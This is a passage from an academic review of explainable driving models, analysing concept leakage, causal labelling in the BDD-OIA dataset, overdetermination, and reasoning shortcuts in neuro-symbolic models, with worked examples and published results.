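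Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion from the same trade-off. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and people will not use an inaccurate model however good its explanations are. The paper's main example is a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra unnamed variables identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

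Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" only if it meets two conditions. The extra variables must contain whatever the concepts lack for the task, and the information about each concept must stay in its own place, where a person can find and correct it. To encourage this, the paper trains the model to predict the right output even after someone has replaced all its concept scores with the true ones. This training favors using the concepts where they help and the extra variables only for the rest. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the most weight in the leaky model and in the nearly leak-free one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the nearly leak-free model. Without the special training, the average was 2.0.

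These results show that a leaky model can use its concepts in much the same way as a model without leakage. They are weaker evidence on whether its explanations are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. That is true if explaining a prediction means explaining why it is the right answer. But if it means explaining why the model gave that output, a leak-free model's concept scores do so in full, because $f$ had no other input. The car may have stopped for a bad reason, but that reason is on the list. An engineer investigating a crash cannot be sure of this with a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts the safety objections that leakage may help a model exploit accidental correlations and may make corrections fail in unfamiliar conditions, and answers only that such shortcuts are a problem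 for neural networks in general.

Removing leakage would not make the concepts themselves correct, either. Schmalwasser and colleagues find that when concept labels come from a vision-language model instead of people, random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but consistent ones do not. If the labelling model always labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer learns them as one concept. Similarly, a labelling model that marked a pedestrian wherever it found a crossing would teach a driving model to treat the two as one.

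The two sides disagree more about terminology than about design. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one variable for everything the task needs that the concepts lack, so that the named variables stay free of this extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage also keeps the extra information separate from the concepts. In the pedestrian example, an unnamed variable would carry the state of the light, and the pedestrian score would be 0.9 in both scenes. The model would still stop because of something its concepts do not name, but with a simple linear $f$, an engineer could see that the unnamed variable, not the pedestrian score, had made the difference.

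## Do the labels record what is in the scene or what caused the action?

Every model described so far learns its reasons from annotators, so what the output "obstacle: person" means depends on how the annotators used that label. They might have marked it whenever somebody was on the road in front of the car, or only when that person was the reason the car should stop. Both policies give the same label at a quiet crossing, but they can give different labels at a junction with traffic lights.

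### Two pairs of frames

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, propose a way to train models from a few labelled examples. In an appendix on what makes BDD-OIA difficult, they show two frames from the dataset in which pedestrians are crossing the street and the car should stop. In the first, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the annotators marked "person". In the second, the traffic light is also red, and the annotators did not mark "person". They explain that the car stops for the people in the first frame and for the light in the second.

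Andolfi and Giunchiglia list this pair as an example of single frames lacking context. But the relevant context is the red light, which they describe as part of the scene. A longer video would show the same people and the same light, and the annotators would still have to decide whether to name one or both. The difficulty comes from how the annotators understood their task. Andolfi and Giunchiglia blur the distinction between being present and causing the stop when they write that the pedestrians at the red light are "not labelled as present". The pedestrians are present, but the annotators left out the part they played in the stop.

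Both frames in another pair have the label "rider" as a reason for stopping. One clearly shows a rider in front of the car. In the other, the rider has left the scene or is already far away (the caption and the text differ slightly). Andolfi and Giunchiglia think the label is correct and that only the earlier frames show why. This can happen because workers saw whole clips, while models receive only the last frame. Andolfi and Giunchiglia add that Sawada and Nakamura, who proposed CBM-AUC, had already pointed out this limitation.

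So a frame can show people but lack the label, or have the label but show no rider. Both would be mistakes if the labels recorded what is visible in the frame, but both can be correct if the labels record what called for the action.

Four frames are only an illustration, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia do not count how often annotators left out people crossing at a red light. The totals for the whole dataset give some support, because annotators marked "obstacle: person" so seldom in these crowded scenes that the label cannot mean "there is a person in view". But most of those pedestrians are probably on the pavement, so the totals don't show how annotators labelled people on the road.

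### Presence and causal role

An object's presence is whether it is in the scene. Its causal role is how it affects the car's action, which it can force, permit, prevent or leave unaffected. A man on the pavement usually has no effect. If he steps off the kerb in front of the car, he forces it to stop. If he is standing in the lane to the left, he prevents the car from moving into that lane but not from continuing ahead.

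A small part of the image is often enough to detect an object, but not to determine whether it caused the action, because that depends on the action and on everything else in the scene. In the two pedestrian frames, crops of the people would look very similar but have opposite labels. The frames differ in the traffic light, which may be a few pixels at the top of the image.

Some of the 21 reasons have names that include the object's role. A person is an "obstacle" only when in the way, so "obstacle: person" does not cover people waiting for a bus. Researchers often shorten the label to "person", which makes it look as if it records only presence. Even the full name does not identify what caused the action in the red-light frame, because people crossing in front of the car are in its way whatever the colour of the light.

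The shortened name can cause trouble when researchers combine the labels with logical rules. One of the rules that Andolfi and Giunchiglia give as examples, with the brackets it evidently needs, is

$$\neg(\text{Car} \lor \text{Person} \lor \text{Rider} \lor \text{OtherObstacle}) \leftrightarrow \text{RoadClear}.$$

The road counts as clear exactly when none of the four obstacles is present. This rule makes sense if the label "person" records whether a person is in the scene. In the red-light frame, however, the annotators did not mark "person", even though people were walking across the road. If they marked no other obstacle either, the road counts as clear under the rule.

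Conditions that permit an action are the hardest to find in the labels. Xu and colleagues count an open lane as an "object" that can make a lane change possible, but none of their 21 reasons is "the lane on the left is open". A scene where the driver can move left because nothing is there may therefore have a label for the action but none for the reason.

### When two causes are each enough

Let $R$ mean that the light is red and $P$ that people are on the crossing in the car's path. Leaving out everything else, the car should stop if either is true:

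$$\text{Stop} = R \lor P.$$

A common test for a cause, also used in law, is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. The table applies this test to all four cases.

| Light is red | People on the crossing | Action | Without the red light | Without the people | "But for" cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go | – | – | – |
| Yes | No | Stop | Go | – | The light |
| No | Yes | Stop | – | Go | The people |
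| Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop | Neither |

In the last case, the car would still have to stop for the people if the light were green, and it would still have to stop for the light if the people were gone. Neither the light nor the people pass the test, although the stop clearly has causes. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more causes are each sufficient for the same result.

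Overdetermination also causes a problem for the idea behind the dataset. Xu and colleagues define action-inducing objects as those whose changes of state should trigger an action, which is close to a "but for" test. If the light turns green while people are still crossing, the car should stay stopped, so on a strict reading the light does not induce the stop. The people don't induce it either, because the car should also stay stopped if they finish crossing while the light is still red.

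They make a related mistake when they discuss who or what is to blame for a failure. They write that if a car drove through an intersection with a red light and people crossing, it must have missed either the pedestrians or the light. But under $R \lor P$, a car that missed only one should still have stopped for the other, so a car that drove through must have missed both, or else noticed at least one and failed to act on it.

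Xu and colleagues recognize that an action can have several causes. In their opening example, they give both a red light and pedestrians as reasons a car slows down. The label format also allows more than one reason. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's red-light frame shows a scene with the same structure, but its annotators gave only one of the two reasons.

The way the task is defined may be one source of this. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as finding the explanation that "best justifies" the action. One person may take "best" literally and tick only the strongest reason, while another may tick every reason that applies.

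### What the formal definitions of cause give

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event rather than a general tendency, partly to deal with cases like this. Their 2005 definition keeps the "but for" test and lets one change some of the other facts before applying it. Roughly, the red light is a cause of the stop if the other facts can be set so that the car would stop if the light is red but not otherwise.

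At the intersection, if no people are on the crossing, the car stops when the light is red and goes when it is green. The stop then depends on the light, so the red light is a cause. The people are a cause too, because if the light is green, the car stops only when they are on the crossing.

Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that other facts can be held fixed only at the values they actually had. If the light changes while the people stay on the crossing, the car still stops, so the light alone is not a cause. The people alone are not a cause either, because without them the car would still stop for the light. The car goes only if both change, so the cause is the pair, and the light and the people are each part of it.

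Under one definition, the light and the people are two causes, and under the other they are two parts of one cause, but they have the same status under both. They also score equally on the measure of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed, which gives a factor $1/(k+1)$ if $k$ other changes are needed before the result depends on it. Here each factor needs one other change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An annotator who names only the light is making a choice that does not follow from $R \lor P$.

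A more detailed model of the junction can justify that choice. People often cross because the light is red for cars, since the same controller shows them a walk signal. If they cross only then, the equations become

$$P = R, \qquad \text{Stop} = R \lor P.$$

If the light had been green all along, the people would have stayed at the kerb and the car could have driven on. If the people had stayed at home, the light would still have been red and the car would still have stopped. Only the light now passes the ordinary "but for" test. It is also the only cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, although the people are still a cause under the 2005 definition.

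An annotator who thinks about the signals in this way has a good reason to mark only "traffic light is red". The reasoning doesn't apply to people who cross against their own signal or are still on the road after the light has changed. We can't tell from the label whether the annotator reasoned this way or simply noticed the light first and stopped there. Two careful annotators who understand the junction differently could label the same scene differently without either making a mistake.

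### A hundred invented stops

A made-up example shows the effect on scores. Suppose a test set has 100 scenes in which the car should stop and people are on the crossing. In 70 of them the light is also red, and the annotators mark only the light. They mark "person" in the other 30. All the annotators follow this policy without error.

Now give a perfect pedestrian detector the task of predicting the "person" label. It finds the people in all 100 scenes. In 30 scenes this agrees with the annotators and in 70 it does not, so

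$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{30+70} = 0.30, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{30} = 1,$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot 30}{2 \cdot 30 + 70 + 0} \approx 0.46.$$

More generally, if annotators leave out the people in a share $q$ of such scenes, a perfect detector has an F1 of $2(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.67 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.18 when $q$ is 0.9. A low score for "obstacle: person" alone therefore doesn't show whether a model fails to detect people or detects them but fails to predict when annotators mention them.

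Training on these labels makes the problem worse. Suppose a network recognizes people perfectly but can't recognize the state of the traffic light. It can't distinguish the 30 labeled scenes from the 70 unlabeled ones, so it gives them all the same output. Binary cross-entropy is lowest when that output is 0.3, the share of scenes with the label, which gives an average loss of 0.61. An output of 0.95 would better reflect that people are present, but its loss is 2.11. The trained network therefore outputs 0.3 for every scene. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the network never reports the people, and its F1 falls from 0.46 to zero.

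### What a model may learn instead

A network whose input shows the traffic light can match the labels exactly by learning to output "person" when people are on the crossing and the light is not red. But other conditions may match the labels just as well. For example, if the 30 scenes with the label are all at crossings with no traffic lights, the network could learn to output "person" when people are on the crossing and no traffic light is in view.

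The table compares these two conditions with a plain detector of people on the crossing.

| Scene | Annotators mark "person" | People on the crossing | People, and light not red | People, and no light in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no traffic light | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People, red light | No | Yes | No | No |
| No people, red light | No | No | No | No |
| People, light has just turned green | Not in the invented data | Yes | Yes | No |

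On the first three kinds of scene, the last two columns are the same and agree perfectly with the annotators, so no score computed from such scenes could show which condition a network had learned. The columns differ when the light turns green while people are still crossing. The network that checks for a red light correctly outputs "person", but the network that checks for any traffic light does not, and its explanation may contain only "traffic light is green".

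In a side-by-side model, the action could still be correct, because the network computes it separately. A passenger would see the car wait and read that the light was green. In a concept bottleneck model, the missing reason can change the action. Take the simplified predictor from the previous section, with

$$s = 4\,\hat{c}_{\text{red}} + 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{person}} - 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{clear}} - 2,$$

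and suppose that the scores for "red" and "clear" are both 0.1 after the light has changed. If the score for "person" is 0.8, then $s = 0.6$ and the probability of stopping is 0.65. If it is 0.1, then $s = -1.5$ and the probability is 0.18. The car would probably drive towards the people. While the light was red, the same fault had been invisible, because the light was enough to stop the car.

BDD-OIA probably has too few scenes of this kind to teach a network the difference. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count only 116 training images labelled "person", though the count is 1,095 under the label names that Hosseini Azad and colleagues use. Only some of these images can show people finishing their crossing in front of a green light, and the network has to learn from those few that the light's colour matters more than its presence.

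Labels that recorded presence would lead to a different error. A model trained on them would learn to name every person in view, so its explanation for a stop at an empty crossing might list "traffic light is red" and "person", even though the person is only waiting for a bus. This is a spurious causal attribution, an explanation that cites something that did not cause the action, even if it is in the scene. A model trained on BDD-OIA's labels is less likely to make that mistake, but it may leave out people who would be reason enough to stop.

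### Contradictory and rare labels

The hundred invented stops contain no annotation errors. BDD-OIA does contain some, but they are a separate problem. Random errors become less harmful as the dataset grows or as more people check each label, but labelling more scenes would not correct a consistent policy of naming only the light.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of images labelled both "move forward" and "stop", which they consider mutually exclusive. The number of such images can be estimated from Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*, a community re-release of BDD-OIA that gives each image only one "safe" action. It has 12,491 images with "forward", the same number that Xu and colleagues report, but 9,810 with "stop", 622 fewer than their 10,432. Whoever converted the labels probably kept "forward" and dropped "stop" when an image had both. If so, 622 images,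 or 2.7% of the dataset, have both labels.

Another 623 images in this version have neither label, mostly because turning is the only action given. The forward and stop labels add up to almost exactly the number of clips because the two groups happen to cancel out. About 95% of the images have one label or the other.

Some of the 622 may not be errors. The category is "stop/slow down", and a car can slow down while it moves forward. Xu and colleagues also wanted labels for every possible action, so an annotator might have marked both "forward" and "stop/slow down" at a yellow light. But a model whose rules make the two actions mutually exclusive cannot reproduce such labels, whatever reasons it predicts.

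Rare reasons cause another difficulty. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's table of the training images, the rarest reason has 100 examples among 16,080, or 0.62%. More examples would help with this, but not with a labelling policy that the model has learned incorrectly.

### Tables that disagree about the names

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's table also adds a third set of names for the reasons to the two compared in the first section. Voxel51's version numbers the 21 reasons from 0 to 20 and counts them separately for training, validation and test images. Added up, its counts are within 14 of those in Xu and colleagues' table for every reason, and its training counts are within 10 of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's. The numbers come in the same order in all three tables. The names do not always match, as these rows show:

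| Position | Xu and colleagues, all images | Voxel51, all images | Andolfi and Giunchiglia, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Obstacle: car, 233 | Obstacle: car, 231 | Obstacle: car, 171 |
| 6 | Obstacle: person, 163 | Obstacle: person, 163 | Obstacle: person, 116 |
| 7 | Obstacle: rider, 5,255 | Obstacle: rider, 5,248 | Obstacle: rider, 3,703 |
| 12 | On the left-turn lane, 154 | On the left-turn lane, 154 | On the right-turn lane, 115 |
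| 18 | On the right-turn lane, 6,081 | On the right-turn lane, 6,070 | On the left-turn lane, 4,303 |

Xu and colleagues report cars in the left-turn lane in 154 scenes and in the right-turn lane in 6,081. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report the reverse. Both versions are odd, because the two turns are about equally common but one has nearly nine times as many labelled reasons as the other. In Xu and colleagues' table, there are 5,064 labels for turning left and 5,470 for turning right, but the three reasons for turning left add up to 1,404 and the three for turning right add up to 12,264. Swapping the sides, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's names do, only moves the imbalance from the right to the left.

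The totals for left and right are similar only under the names that Hosseini Azad and colleagues use. The reasons in favour add up to 1,132 for the left and 1,404 for the right, and the reasons against to 12,677 and 12,264. This is one more reason to prefer their names, but it is still indirect evidence. Voxel51 uses the same names as Xu and colleagues, but this adds little support for those names, because whoever prepared the re-release may have copied them from the 2020 paper. To settle the question, someone would have to look at a few dozen images labelled at each position and see what they have in common.

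How to interpret the paired frames depends on which names are correct. Position 7 is "rider" in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's table but "traffic light is red" in Hosseini Azad and colleagues' table. If Andolfi and Giunchiglia used the wrong name when they looked up their two rider frames, the annotators may have marked a red light in both, and the rider's absence would not conflict with the label. The pedestrian pair would need checking too, because the position Andolfi and Giunchiglia call "person" is "obstacle: others" in Hosseini Azad and colleagues' table.

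The argument about overdetermination would hold without these four frames, because people cross at red lights every day, annotators have to decide what to mark in those scenes, and Xu and colleagues never say that both reasons are required. The claim that BDD-OIA's annotators usually chose the light alone rests on the frames. With one pair of frames and an unresolved question about the names, that claim is plausible but not established.

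### Why not label everything in view?

Xu and colleagues had good reasons not to ask annotators to list everything in the scene, although this would have avoided the question of causes. They chose only crowded scenes, so "vehicle present" and "pedestrian present" would apply to nearly all of them. A label that applies to 99 scenes in 100 carries only 0.08 bits of information and can hardly help to distinguish scenes that require a stop from those with a green light and a clear road. They also argue that better detection of half-hidden people on the pavement is unlikely to improve driving. A list of twenty objects would also be of little use to a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped.

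Reason labels are meant to record what is relevant to the driver's next action. An object can be relevant without being the only cause of the action. One way to define relevance is to call an object relevant if the action would depend on it after some realistic change to the rest of the scene. By this definition, the people on the crossing are relevant, because if the light turned green, they would be the only thing that should keep the car waiting. The parked cars at the intersection are not relevant, because whether the light is red or green, they make no difference to whether the car should stop or go.

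By this definition, the red-light frame should have both labels, and so should Xu and colleagues' own example. The reason for leaving out the parked cars therefore does not apply to the people. Annotators could also use one field to record that people are on the crossing and another to record how they affect the action. Schemes that annotate causal links attempt this in different ways. With separate fields, a model could learn to detect the people in all 100 invented scenes, including the 70 where the light alone would have stopped the car.

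## How can a model choose the right action from the wrong concepts?

A model can also learn concepts from actions alone, without reason labels, if it is given traffic rules that connect concepts to actions. Annotators then don't have to mark 21 reasons in every scene or decide whether to include the people at a red light. But different concepts can lead to the same correct actions under the same rules, and this training doesn't favour the concepts whose names match what is on the road.

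### Rules on top of a concept detector

Researchers call such rules prior knowledge because a person writes them before training starts. A model that combines them with a neural network is neuro-symbolic. The network gives each concept a probability, and a reasoning layer computes the actions from those probabilities. The model has the same structure as a concept bottleneck model whose label predictor $f$ consists of fixed rules, but its training usually differs because it uses only the action labels. Researchers then use BDD-OIA's reason labels only to test the concepts after training.

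*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* gives these rules for going and stopping on BDD-OIA, where $\lor$ means "or", $\Rightarrow$ "implies" and $\neg$ "not":

$$\text{GreenLight} \lor \text{FollowTraffic} \lor \text{RoadClear} \Rightarrow \text{Forward}$$

$$\text{RedLight} \lor \text{TrafficSign} \lor \text{Obstacle} \Rightarrow \text{Stop}$$

$$\text{Stop} \Rightarrow \neg\text{Forward}$$

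"Obstacle" covers cars, people, riders and anything else in the way. For turning, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the rules from the first section, which allow a turn only if at least one condition favours it and none counts against it.

Taken literally, the rules for going and stopping contradict each other when the light is green and somebody is on the crossing. The green light implies "forward", the person implies "stop", and the third rule doesn't allow both. In practice stopping must take priority, because Marconato and colleagues counted 280 combinations of concepts that lead to "stop", and the six conditions for stopping can be combined in only $2^6 - 1 = 63$ ways. The other 217 must include a green light or some other condition for going.

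The reasoning layer also has to deal with concepts that are uncertain. DeepProbLog, one of the best-known neuro-symbolic systems, adds up probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\big[(c, y) \text{ satisfies the rules}\big]\; p(c \mid x).$$

Here $c$ is one combination of concepts, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives it for image $x$, and $Z$ makes the action probabilities sum to one. The introduction *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified BDD-OIA in which the car stops exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives the red light a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2. The probability that neither is present is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If "stop" is the right action, the loss is $-\ln 0.92$, or about 0.08.

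If the two numbers are swapped, so that the network gives the red light 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.9 for the same image, the probability of stopping is still 0.92 and the loss is still 0.08. Training changes a network only in ways that lower the loss, so it cannot correct the swap.

### What the actions leave open

Let $g$ be the true concepts of a scene and $\beta(c)$ the action that the rules give for concepts $c$. A map $\alpha$ describes what the network does to the concepts: it takes each true combination $g$ to the combination that the network predicts. The intended map leaves every combination as it is. A reasoning shortcut is any other map for which

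$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in training.}$$

The network gets at least one combination wrong, yet the rules turn its predictions into the correct action for every training scene. The definition also covers a network that makes no mistakes in training and is wrong only about a combination absent from the training data.

We can count the shortcuts in a small case with the three concepts that Marconato and colleagues (2026) use: green light, red light and pedestrian. The car stops exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, and goes when there is a green light and neither of the other two. Of the eight combinations, six contain a red light or a pedestrian and give "stop". Only a green light alone gives "go". The empty combination gives neither action, so it is not allowed.

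Suppose that the training set has three kinds of scene, each with one concept present. The network must take the green-light scene to the one combination that gives "go". It may take the red-light scene to any of the six that give "stop", and the pedestrian scene likewise. That makes

$$1 \times 6 \times 6 = 36$$

maps that get every action right, of which one is intended and 35 are shortcuts. (The total is arithmetic from the rules in their example, not a figure they print. In another passage they count the empty combination as "stop", which would make it 49.)

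The table shows the intended map and three of the shortcuts.

| True scene | Intended | Every red light becomes a pedestrian | Every pedestrian becomes a red light | The two change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | green light | green light | green light | green light |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | red light | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light |
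| Correct actions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Suppose a car's network labels every red light as a pedestrian. At a red light with nobody crossing, the car correctly stops, but the explanation for stopping is "pedestrian". In the leakage described earlier, the stated concept was true, but the decision depended on something hidden in its score. Here the car stops because its "pedestrian" variable is on, and anyone can follow the rule from that variable to the action. The explanation identifies the right variable, but the variable's name is wrong because it responds to red lights as well as to people.

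Adding a rule that red and green lights cannot occur together helps a little. It removes two of the six combinations for "stop", which leaves $1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16$ maps. All four maps in the table remain, because none of them predicts a red and a green light together.

More scenes don't help much either. The three kinds of scene don't constrain how the network maps the four allowed combinations that contain two or three concepts. If it may map each of those to any of the seven allowed combinations, $36 \times 7^4 = 86{,}436$ maps fit the training data. Even if the training set were error-free and contained all seven combinations, $1 \times 6^6 = 46{,}656$ maps would still fit, including the three shortcuts in the table.

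Most of this freedom arises because the network can use the whole image to predict every concept, so a red light can make it predict "pedestrian". If each predicted concept could depend only on the true concept of the same name, only two maps would fit the three scenes, the intended one and one that also reports a green light in every scene. Concepts can be separated this way in the field's standard exercise, summing handwritten digits, because each digit has its own image, whereas a street scene shows everything in one image.

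The full rules allow far more ways to get the right action from the wrong concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues counted 7 combinations of concepts for "forward", 280 for "stop" and one for neither. If every combination occurs in the data and the network can learn any map, $7^7 \times 280^{280}$ maps give the right actions, a number with 692 digits. Choosing a different neuro-symbolic system would not reduce this number. According to the 2026 introduction, the systems handle uncertain concepts differently, but they all give the same action once the concepts are certain, so they all allow the same maps. The introduction also reports a 2024 proof by Yang and colleagues that if a label fits more than one combination, a sufficiently flexible network can make no errors on the labels while its error on the concepts grows without limit.

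These results describe what training permits, but they don't measure how likely a particular network is to learn a shortcut. People and traffic lights look nothing alike, so if a network starts from a detector trained on both, keeping them apart might be easier than merging them, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### What a model learned on BDD-OIA

Marconato and colleagues ran such an experiment on BDD-OIA in 2023. They chose DeepProbLog because it was the only system they considered that guarantees its actions obey the rules. They trained it with and without reason labels, and with and without an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the values of each concept about equally often. They compared it with a detector trained on the reason labels alone, applying the rules to its finished predictions, and with CBM-AUC, the bottleneck model with extra unnamed variables.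 The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Reason labels in training | Actions, mean F1 | Reasons, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | no | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | no | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DeepProbLog | yes | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | yes | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Detector first, rules afterwards | yes | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| CBM-AUC | yes | 0.708 | 0.621 |

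The two versions with the best action scores have the worst reason scores, so an engineer who picked a model by action score would pick one of these two. Reason labels raised DeepProbLog's reason score by 0.211 and lowered its action score by 0.032.

Across ten networks trained without reason labels or the entropy term, the standard deviation was 0.001 for the action score and 0.062 for the reason score. The networks were almost equally good at choosing actions but differed considerably in their concepts, as one would expect if many maps fit the actions equally well.

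The reason scores are on a different scale from those in the earlier table of published results, where CBM-AUC's mean was 0.342 rather than 0.621. The higher figure probably also includes credit for correctly leaving reasons out, as Dong and colleagues' means may do. If the scores work this way, a model that never named a reason would score about 0.47 with BDD-OIA's label counts, which is higher than plain DeepProbLog's 0.394.

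Marconato and colleagues also compared true and predicted combinations of concepts on the training images. For some actions, DeepProbLog trained without reason labels predicted the same combination whatever the true one was. If that happens for "stop", the model gives the same reasons for stopping at a red light as for stopping for a rider. Papers on reasoning shortcuts usually introduce them with a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, but the confusion in this experiment was broader because it merged many different situations.

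When training included reason labels, the predicted combinations were much closer to the true ones, except for left turns. Marconato and colleagues attribute the exception to the annotations. In many scenes labelled "turn left", the annotators had marked none of the concepts that the rule needs, and every version of the model learned to leave them out too.

### An emergency vehicle in a synthetic street

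BDD-OIA is a fixed set of photographs, so researchers cannot use it to create a situation in which a particular confusion would matter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* therefore introduces SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same actions, concepts and rules. SDD-OIA is part of rsbench, a collection of tasks on which shortcuts are possible. A program picks the actions, then picks concepts that lead to them under the rules, and then renders a three-dimensional street scene containing those concepts. The concept labels come directly from the scene description, so no annotator has to judge whether a pedestrian mattered.

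After training, the test changes the rules so that the vehicle may pass a red light in an emergency. (The printed formula applies both the old and the new rule when there is *no* emergency, evidently a misprint.) A network with the intended concepts could adopt the new rule at once. A network that labels every red light as a pedestrian would make an ambulance wait at a red light even if the crossing is empty. One that labels every pedestrian as a red light might drive the ambulance at people, because it treats them as a light it may pass. Under the original rules, these two networks chose the same actions.

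The paper also measures concept collapse, the degree to which a model maps different true concepts to the same few predicted ones. If a test has $m$ possible combinations of concepts and the model ever predicts only $p$ of them, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

A red light and a pedestrian can occur in four combinations: neither, only the red light, only the pedestrian, or both. A network that reports every red light as a pedestrian predicts only "neither" and "pedestrian", so its collapse is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. A network that consistently swaps the two concepts still uses all four combinations, so its collapse is zero. A low collapse therefore doesn't mean that the concepts are correct.

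The researchers tested five kinds of model. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, use the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replaces true and false with degrees of truth. The third, a concept bottleneck model, learned its last layer from data and had labels for nine of the concepts in about 700 scenes. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a network that uses image features from the vision-language model CLIP. Neither has a concept layer, so the researchers estimated their concepts afterwards with TCAV, a method for finding directions in a network's internal values that correspond to a concept.

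| Model | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 | Collapse | Actions under the emergency rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Network with CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's result is the easiest to interpret because the model applies its rules exactly. The right actions in SDD-OIA follow from the rules, so with perfect concepts its actions would have stayed correct under the new rules. Its score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, which means that its concepts were too poor to support the new rules as well as they had supported the original ones.

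The comparison between models is harder to interpret. The network with CLIP features had the lowest concept score and lost the least, 0.09, while the concept bottleneck had the highest concept score and lost 0.15. One reason may be that TCAV adds noise, as the paper acknowledges, so the concept scores of the last two models are weaker evidence of what those models can distinguish. Another is that those models have no rules to replace, so their results under the emergency rules presumably show how well their learned patterns carry over rather than whether their concepts have the right meaning. Of the two rule-based systems, DeepProbLog lost more than Logic Tensor Networks (0.18 against 0.10), but the difference could be chance, since the standard deviations of their emergency scores were 0.09 and 0.06.

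An average over all the actions also doesn't show which confusion caused the errors. Showing that the models mistook people for red lights would require selecting the emergency scenes with a pedestrian in the way and counting how often each model chose to go.

More recent vision-language models can recognize a pedestrian before anyone trains them to drive, but they may still reason incorrectly about what they recognize. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) used rsbench to test such models on three tasks, none of which involved driving: adding handwritten numbers, computing the exclusive-or of handwritten zeros and ones, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. After training on images with few objects, the models were accurate on similar images but failed on images with more objects, even though the rule was the same and the prompt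 stated it. Larger models recognized the objects better but did not necessarily reason better.

Chen and colleagues then had the model only name the objects and had a logic circuit apply the rule exactly. For addition, the model might read "640, 280" and the circuit would return 920. This combination was more accurate on the larger images in all three tasks. It also removes the source of the shortcuts described above, because the model doesn't learn what a "3" is from whether sums are correct. But the emergency test is almost the reverse of theirs, because it keeps the concepts and changes the rule. Their results suggest that separating recognition from rules would help an ambulance too, but they don't show this for street scenes, where recognizing a pedestrian is only part of deciding whether the pedestrian is in the way.

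### Does BDD-OIA have true concepts?

The theory compares predicted concepts with true ones. It assumes that each image has exactly one true combination of concepts and that this combination determines the action. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues write that BDD-OIA meets both conditions. The rsbench paper, which shares several authors with the introduction, is more cautious. Its program counts the shortcuts in tasks that meet the theory's conditions, and it covers every task in the collection except BDD-OIA.

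The concept "pedestrian" has been described in two ways. In the simplified example of 2026, it means that a pedestrian is present, and the vehicle must stop whenever one is visible. BDD-OIA images contain eight pedestrians on average, and more than half of the scenes are labelled "move forward", so a car that obeyed this rule there would hardly ever move. Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead describe the 21 concepts as the reasons behind each action. The rule makes sense on that reading, but then the "true" concept already includes an annotator's judgement.

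In the earlier frame with people crossing at a red light, the annotators marked only the light. A network that correctly detects both would predict "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rules would still give "stop". If the annotators' labels count as the truth, this network has predicted the right action from the wrong concepts, so by the formal definition it has learned a reasoning shortcut, even though both of its detections are correct. In other scenes with the same label, the crossing is empty, and the network would correctly predict only the light. The annotated concepts therefore don't determine what a correct detector should output.

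The second condition fails more visibly for left turns. The rule requires at least one of the three reasons that permit a left turn. Under either Xu and colleagues' or Hosseini Azad and colleagues' label names, those three account for at most 24% of the left turns, even if no scene has two of them. In the other left-turn scenes, the annotated reasons give the wrong action, and a model can reach the right action only by predicting a reason that the annotators did not mark. This is not a shortcut in the formal sense, because in a formal shortcut the true concepts always lead to the right action. Many of these scenes are probably moves into an open lane, which the list of reasons does not cover.

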